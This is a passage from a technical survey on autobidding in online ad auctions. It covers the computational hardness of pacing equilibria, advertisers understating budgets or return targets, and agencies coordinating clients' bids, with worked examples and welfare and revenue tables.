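Predicted values reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the platform sets reserves from value signals of accuracy γ, as described earlier, guaranteeing any factor below 2/(1 + γ) is still NP-hard. Selecting a better equilibrium could therefore improve the guarantee at most from 1.5 to 1.33 for γ = 0.5, and from 1.10 to 1.05 for γ = 0.9.

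The problem is also hard when bidders keep learning and never settle. Anagnostides and colleagues consider agents that meet their return targets on average and raise their multipliers after a long period with plenty of slack. Finding a sequence of bids within a factor of 2e/(2e − 1), or about 1.23, of the best such sequence is NP-hard. The factor is lower because the proof for these loosely defined bidders uses an easier puzzle and no gates that combine two signals. Whether a fast algorithm could guarantee a factor between 1.23 and 2 is an open question.

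### Budget-only markets

The proof for return targets doesn't transfer to the markets that NCB covers, because it relies on agents passing signals through slack, which agents with only a budget don't have. But Conitzer and colleagues prove that in budget-only markets, finding the equilibrium with the highest total value is NP-hard. For the same kind of market, Liu (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability of Pacing and Throttling Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions*, proves that finding even a very rough equilibrium is PPAD-hard. For example, it remains hard if an agent may hold back its bids whenever it has spent at least 10% of its budget.

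Both papers cap multipliers at 1, while NCB caps them at A, but this makes no real difference because multiplying every value by A turns one model into the other. NCB's smoothed auction differs from these models but comes close to them when there is very little smoothing. So there is no reason to expect NCB to find the best equilibrium in every market.

These theorems concern the worst case. The markets in the proofs work like circuits, with values and budgets chosen so that each agent passes on a precise signal, and ordinary advertisers are unlikely to form one. Liu cites work by Chen, Morgenstern and Yang in which equilibria become tractable when values are spread out instead of concentrated at particular points. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions with Few Goods*, give a fast exact method for markets with a small, fixed number of slots. It also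 works with many slots if they fall into a few types and each bidder values slots of the same type equally.

A platform might therefore group similar slots, compute equilibria for the simplified market and use them as starting points for the full one. It should also repeat the search from other starting points and keep the best result, since a single run can't rule out a better equilibrium. If all the runs end at nearly the same welfare, changing the auction is more likely to recover the remaining loss than searching further.

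## Anticipating how advertisers respond: misreported goals and joint bidding

The methods described so far rely on the budgets and return targets that advertisers state, and advertisers can state whatever serves them best. The shop mentioned earlier, which earns $8 on each sale but tells its agent to pay at most $5, does this. Advertisers can also hire the same agency to bid for them, which can then stop its clients from bidding against each other. A platform that changes its agents or its auction rules should expect both responses.

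### Choosing a budget as a move in a game

*Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) models two nested games. In the outer game, each advertiser gives its agent a budget and a maximum bid, which in this model has the same effect as a return target. In the inner game, each agent uses a single multiplier to bid in first-price auctions. The agents reach the unique market-clearing prices discussed earlier, so an advertiser can predict the result of each instruction. The agents only try to win as much as they can within their limits, but the advertisers may also care about money left over.

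In one example, a bundle of identical slots is worth $10 to advertiser 1 and $8 to advertiser 2, and both want to maximize value minus payment. The outer game has many equilibria, with prices for the bundle between $4.44 and $10.

| | Both state a budget of $8 | They state $2.47 and $1.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1's share of the slots | 100% | 56% |
| Total value | $10 | $9.11 |
| Advertiser 1's gain | $2 | $3.09 |
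| Advertiser 2's gain | $0 | $1.58 |
| Platform revenue | $8 | $4.44 |

In the second column, advertiser 1 could win the whole bundle by spending $8, but its gain would drop to $2. Both advertisers do better than in the first column without having agreed on anything. Total value is 9% lower, and the platform's revenue is 44% lower.

They hold back because a larger budget also raises the price of the slots an advertiser was already winning, and this effect grows with its share. If a rival spends $1, an advertiser gets 90% of the bundle by spending $9, but needs $99 to get 99%. In equilibrium, an advertiser with money to spare therefore satisfies

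v ≤ p/(1 − x),

where v is the bundle's value to it, p is the bundle's price and x is its share. For advertiser 1 in the second column, p/(1 − x) is exactly $10.

The inequality limits how much welfare such behaviour can waste. Suppose the best allocation would give an advertiser a larger share, x*. The value it misses is v(x* − x), which is at most p(x* − x)/(1 − x), and therefore at most px*. Added up over all such advertisers, the missing value is at most p, the platform's revenue. Every other advertiser misses nothing, because it has either spent its true budget or already wins at least its best share. The best possible liquid welfare is therefore at most the welfare achieved plus revenue, which is at most twice the welfare achieved. Feng and colleagues prove this factor of 2 for slots of all kinds, and for advertisers who value each extra click less than the last or mind each extra dollar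 more.

The example showing that the factor of 2 cannot be improved depends on the welfare measure. One advertiser values the bundle of slots at $100 but has only $1 to spend, and another values it at $1 and has no budget limit. In equilibrium, the first wins everything for $1, so liquid welfare is $1. Giving the first advertiser 1% of the slots and the second 99% would raise liquid welfare to $1.99. But total value, ignoring budgets, would fall from $100 to $1.99, so few people would call the equilibrium wasteful.

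Some markets have no equilibrium in which every advertiser settles on one instruction. Suppose two advertisers have $0.50 each, and each values its favourite slot at $1 and the other's favourite at $0.50. If both state their true budgets, each pays $0.50 for its favourite. Advertiser 1 could instead state $0.25 and keep its slot, because advertiser 2 gets equally good value for money from its own. Whatever fixed instructions the two choose, at least one of them can gain by changing its own.

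There is always a mixed equilibrium, in which advertisers randomise, and the best possible welfare is proven to be at most 4 times the welfare in any such equilibrium. The proof considers an advertiser that switches to stating a budget equal to the average cost of its best share at the prices that would hold without it. Its own spending pushes prices up, but on average it still wins at least half the value of that share. Since the switch cannot benefit the advertiser in equilibrium, half of what it could contribute to welfare is at most its current gain plus the average price of its best share. Summed over advertisers, this means the best possible welfare is at most 2(W + R), and therefore at most 4W, where W is welfare and R is revenue. The true worst-case factor is between 2 and 4. The same range applies when advertisers don't know each other's values or budgets.

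### Why advertisers need to be able to state a budget

A platform might simplify its interface by asking advertisers only for a maximum bid or a return target. Feng and colleagues show that the loss can then grow in proportion to the number of advertisers.

In a version of their example, 100 small advertisers each value a bundle of slots at $10,000 but have only $0.50 to spend. Two larger advertisers have $1 each, and each values the bundle at $2 on 99% of days and at nothing on the others. If the small advertisers split the bundle equally, each gets a share worth $100, far more than its budget, so liquid welfare is 100 × $0.50 = $50.

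If advertisers can state only a maximum bid, the small ones bid no more than $0.50, because a higher bid might win the whole bundle and cost more than they have. The larger ones bid up to $1 for the same reason and win nearly every day. Average liquid welfare is about $2, or 1/25 of the maximum possible. With 1,000 small advertisers, the fraction would be roughly 1/250.

If advertisers can state budgets, each small advertiser can bid high and still cap its bill at $0.50. The factors of 2 and 4 hold even when advertisers can state only a budget. The example is extreme, with values 20,000 times as large as budgets, but the risk is ordinary, because an advertiser that can't cap its total bill has to bid as if competition might disappear.

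### Misstating a target to one's own agent

*Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2024) shows that a value maximiser can gain in a second-price auction by reporting tighter limits than its true ones, even though looser limits let its agent buy more. The paper's example for return targets has three slots, with these expected sales.

| | Slot A | Slot B | Slot C |
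|---|---|---|---|
| Advertiser 1 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Advertiser 2 | 10 | 13 | 100 |

Advertiser 1 is willing to pay up to $0.60 per sale and advertiser 2 up to $0.70. Advertiser 2 states its target truthfully.

| Advertiser 1 states | Agents' bids per expected sale | Advertiser 1 wins | Advertiser 1 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.60 (the truth) | $1.00 and $2.38 | A, 40 sales | $23.80, or about $0.60 a sale |
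| $0.40 | $1.60 and $1.20 | A and B, 70 sales | $27.60, or about $0.39 a sale |

Both rows are equilibria. In the first, A and B together would cost advertiser 1 $54.74, but its target allows only $42. In the second, B and C together would cost advertiser 2 $80, but its target allows only $79.10. Advertiser 1 gets more sales at a lower price by stating a stricter target, because the market moves to an equilibrium in which its rival bids half as much.

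But the market could have reached the same equilibrium without the lie, because the bids in the second row are also an equilibrium when advertiser 1 states $0.60. Advertiser 1 could also end up with nothing under either statement, for instance if the agents bid $0.60 and $3.00 per expected sale. Alimohammadi and colleagues state that the second row is the only possible allocation when advertiser 1 states $0.40, but these bids are a counterexample. So whether the lie helps advertiser 1 depends on which equilibrium follows each statement.

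Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, therefore consider two kinds of advertiser. A cautious advertiser compares the worst equilibrium when it reports its true target with the worst when it misreports, and an optimistic one compares the best equilibria. By either comparison, an advertiser never gains by understating its target in second-price auctions where agents can bid separately on each slot. When each agent uses a single multiplier, Liaw and Zhu prove this only for two advertisers. In the example, advertiser 1's best case is 70 sales and its worst is none, whichever target it reports.

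This result gives a platform only limited reassurance. The proof that a lie can leave an advertiser no better off than the truth relies on winners bidding so high that nobody can challenge them. Real agents may never bid like that, so an advertiser that has tried several targets and seen how its market reacts could still find a lie that benefits it.

The result also doesn't extend to budgets. In another example by Alimohammadi and colleagues, an advertiser with $20 may win a value of only 42.1 if it states its true budget. If it states $10, it wins 72.1 in every equilibrium, assuming that no agent uses a multiplier above 1. Even the cautious advertiser would then prefer to understate its budget. But the rival's agent has to leave $29 of its $49 unspent while bidding only about a fifth of its values. An agent that raises its bids whenever it has money left would not keep bidding that low.

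For two advertisers with budgets and many small slots, a formula shows when an understatement can help. Each agent pays the other's bids on the slots it wins, so if both spend their whole budgets,

B₁/B₂ = r × (2's value for the slots 1 wins) ÷ (1's value for the slots 2 wins),

where r is agent 2's multiplier divided by agent 1's. A higher r moves slots from advertiser 1 to advertiser 2, which lowers the fraction that follows r. If many slots change hands, the fraction falls faster than r rises, so a larger budget for advertiser 1 goes with a lower r and more slots. If few change hands, the effect of r dominates. There is then an equilibrium in which a larger budget gives advertiser 1 fewer slots, although another equilibrium without this problem also exists. Alimohammadi and colleagues conclude that advertisers have little reason to misstate their limits when they compete closely for all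 the same slots.

First-price auctions have the same problem if agents can bid separately on each slot. If each agent must use one multiplier for all slots, a value maximiser never gains by misstating its limits, which is another argument for uniform bidding. The advertisers who stated budgets of $2.47 and $1.98 were also in a first-price market with one multiplier each, but they gained from understating them because they cared about the money left over.

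A platform that bases reserve prices on stated targets gives advertisers a further reason to understate them. Suppose a slot is expected to bring one sale, and the platform sets the reserve at half of what the advertiser says a sale is worth. An advertiser that would pay $10 for a sale faces a reserve of $5, but it can lower the reserve to $3 by stating $6. It then saves $2 whenever no rival bids more than $3. The welfare guarantees for reserves then hold for the stated values rather than the true ones.

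### When only the strongest client bids

Guan and colleagues study a simple rule that an agency can use to coordinate the advertisers it represents in second-price auctions. In each auction, the client with the highest value bids and the others bid zero. The clients are value maximisers with return targets, and their values are independent draws from one distribution.

Let d be the highest bid from outside the coalition, v₁ the highest value among its members and v₂ the second-highest. The condition for coordination to help is that

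Δ = average of [max(v₂ − d, 0) − max(d − v₁, 0)] ≥ 0.

The first term is the money saved when members stop bidding against each other. The second is the most the coalition can lose when its bidder outbids an outsider who bid more than the slot is worth to that bidder. If Δ is at least zero, each of the N members gains at least Δ/N per auction in value minus payment. This holds on average for any algorithm that never bids below value, and it makes return targets easier to meet. The proof compares three situations:

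1. The members bid independently, at or above their values. If they all bid exactly their values instead, none of them does worse. Bidding one's value is optimal in a second-price auction, and the others' lower bids can only reduce prices.
2. Now only the top member bids. If v₁ is above d, it wins in both cases, but it pays d instead of the larger of d and v₂.
3. If d is above v₁, the coalition would have won nothing with truthful bids. The top member may now win by overbidding and lose at most d − v₁.

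The coalition therefore gains at least Δ per auction on average. Each member is equally likely to have the highest value, so each gets 1/N of the gain.

If there are four members, and values and outside bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the saving averages 1/5 and the largest possible loss averages 1/30. So Δ is 1/6, and each member gains at least 1/24 per auction. For N members, the same calculation gives Δ = (N − 2)/(2(N + 2)), which is zero for two members and 1/10 for three. If Δ is negative, the guarantee fails, and with some overbidding algorithms every member does worse under coordination.

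The coalition's total value also rises if its agents adjust their multipliers with a standard family of learning rules, whether or not Δ is positive. The table shows results from three of the eight simulated settings, averaged per auction over 100 runs. The payments are calculated from the other two columns.

| Setting | Value, independent → joint | Value minus payment | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
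| Two members, outside bids evenly spread up to 0.9 | 0.643 → 0.666 | −0.011 → 0.220 | 0.654 → 0.446 |
| Four members, outside bids evenly spread up to 1 | 0.774 → 0.800 | −0.077 → 0.302 | 0.851 → 0.498 |
| Four members, prices from the iPinYou dataset | 0.620 → 0.928 | −0.040 → 0.155 | 0.660 → 0.773 |

The last row uses data from a bidding competition, but it is less realistic than that source suggests. The dataset records only winning prices and doesn't identify the bidders, so Guan and colleagues drew the members' values at random from those prices. For the outside bids, they drew from the same prices and multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 2.

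If members' values come from different distributions, the coalition as a whole still gains under somewhat stronger assumptions, but an individual member may lose. The agency could compensate that member out of the others' gains.

### Who pays for the coalition's gain

Guan and colleagues report only the coalition's results, but the setting with four members and evenly spread bids also shows how outsiders fared. The highest of four such values averages 0.8, so a coalition value of 0.800 means the coalition won practically every auction. The theory predicts this when Δ is positive. The members save so much by not competing that their agents keep raising their multipliers, using the slack to outbid everyone else, as bidder 1 did in the two-slot market.

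Suppose the outside bid comes from a fifth advertiser who bids its true value. If all five bid truthfully, the best match would win every auction and total value would average 0.833, of which the four members would win 0.667. With joint bidding, the members win 0.8 and the fifth advertiser wins nothing. The coalition's gain of 0.133 is smaller than the outsider's loss of 0.167, so total value falls by 4%. Independent agents that overbid also waste some value, so we can't tell from the coalition's gain over them whether total welfare rose or fell. If the outside bid is only a reserve price, no outsider loses a slot.

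Coordination can also prevent the welfare loss caused by independent bidding. If one agency represents both bidders in the two-slot market and applies the rule, bidder 1 leaves slot B to bidder 2. Total value rises from 1.1 to 2, and the platform's revenue falls from 1 to 0.

An agency also needs its clients to stay. *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes algorithms that leave every client better off than the best it could do under independent bidding. *The Power of Media Agencies in Ad Auctions* (Romano, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2022) uses payments between the agency and its clients, set so that no client wants to leave. It also studies the more realistic case in which the agency can charge its clients but not pay them.

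### Agencies in search auctions

In a generalised second-price auction, an agency can lower prices without changing any ad's position. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) describes a market with four slots that get 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. Five advertisers value a click at $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, and care about value minus payment. If they bid independently, the platform earns $96.

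An agency that represents the top two advertisers can lower the second advertiser's bid from $3.15 to just above the third's bid of $2.30. The second advertiser keeps its slot and its price, while the top advertiser's bill falls from $63 to about $46. If the agency also represents the fourth advertiser, it can lower that bid from $1.60 to just over $1. This makes the third slot cheaper, so the third advertiser has less reason to move up and lowers its bid to $2, even though the agency doesn't represent it. The agency can then lower the second advertiser's bid again. The same reasoning gives these revenues for both auction formats.

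| Agency's clients | Generalised second-price | VCG |
|---|---|---|
| None | $96 | $96 |
| First and second | $79 | $86 |
| First, second and fourth | $67 | $77 |

Every ad keeps its slot, so total value stays at $159 and the only effect is a transfer from the platform. Decarolis and colleagues find that in other cases joint bidding can also put ads in the wrong order in the generalised second-price auction. VCG does better on both revenue and efficiency. Competition between agencies does not reliably fix these problems, because with several agencies there may be no stable set of bids.

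The main field evidence concerns the platform's revenue. Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021), in *From mad men to maths men*, grouped nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions into markets by theme and examined what happened when intermediaries merged. They estimate that the average rise in concentration associated with these mergers lowered the platform's revenue by about 11%. They note that intermediaries improve automated bidding and pool data, but weaken competition when they represent rival advertisers. Advertisers and their agencies may have kept some or all of the revenue the platform lost, so the 11% doesn't measure lost welfare.

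According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the estimate leaves out how platforms might respond, for instance by offering bidding tools directly to advertisers, letting them bypass intermediaries. Decarolis warns that such moves could help platforms keep their monopoly power, and suggests that regulators watch them. An outside agency may no longer set individual bids on a platform that runs most of the agents itself, but it could still coordinate its clients through the budgets and targets it states for them.

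Competition authorities would find collusion by an agency hard to prove. Decarolis and colleagues find that an agency's most profitable bids amount to a form of collusion even if no client asks for it. They also model an agency that uses only bids an antitrust authority could not tell apart from competitive ones. This agency still lowers the platform's revenue, though it wastes no value. An authority would therefore probably need the agency's contracts, instructions or software as well as its bids. The legality of joint bidding is a separate question from whether it wastes value, and may depend on the country and on what the agency and its clients agreed.

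### Telling better matching from lower prices

The platform's revenue fell in all four of these examples, whatever happened to total value.

| Response | Total value | Platform revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Two-slot market: one agency for both bidders | 1.1 → 2 | 1 → 0 |
| Search auction: one agency for the top two | 159 → 159 | 96 → 79 |
| Four members and one outsider: from truthful to joint bidding | 0.833 → 0.8 | 0.667 → 0.5 |
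| Two advertisers understate their budgets | 10 → 9.11 | 8 → 4.44 |

To tell these cases apart, someone has to add up the value won by all bidders, including those outside the coalition. Only the platform has the data to do this, but it has a financial interest in the answer, so an authority should ask for the slot-level data, not just a summary. A cleaner test would split auctions, budgets and targets into two halves, as in the live tests described earlier, and have the agency bid jointly in only one half.

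If joint bidding improves matching, the platform can use reserve prices to recover some of the revenue without breaking up the coalition. In the two-slot market, the half-value reserves described earlier would raise revenue from 0 to 1 without lowering total value.
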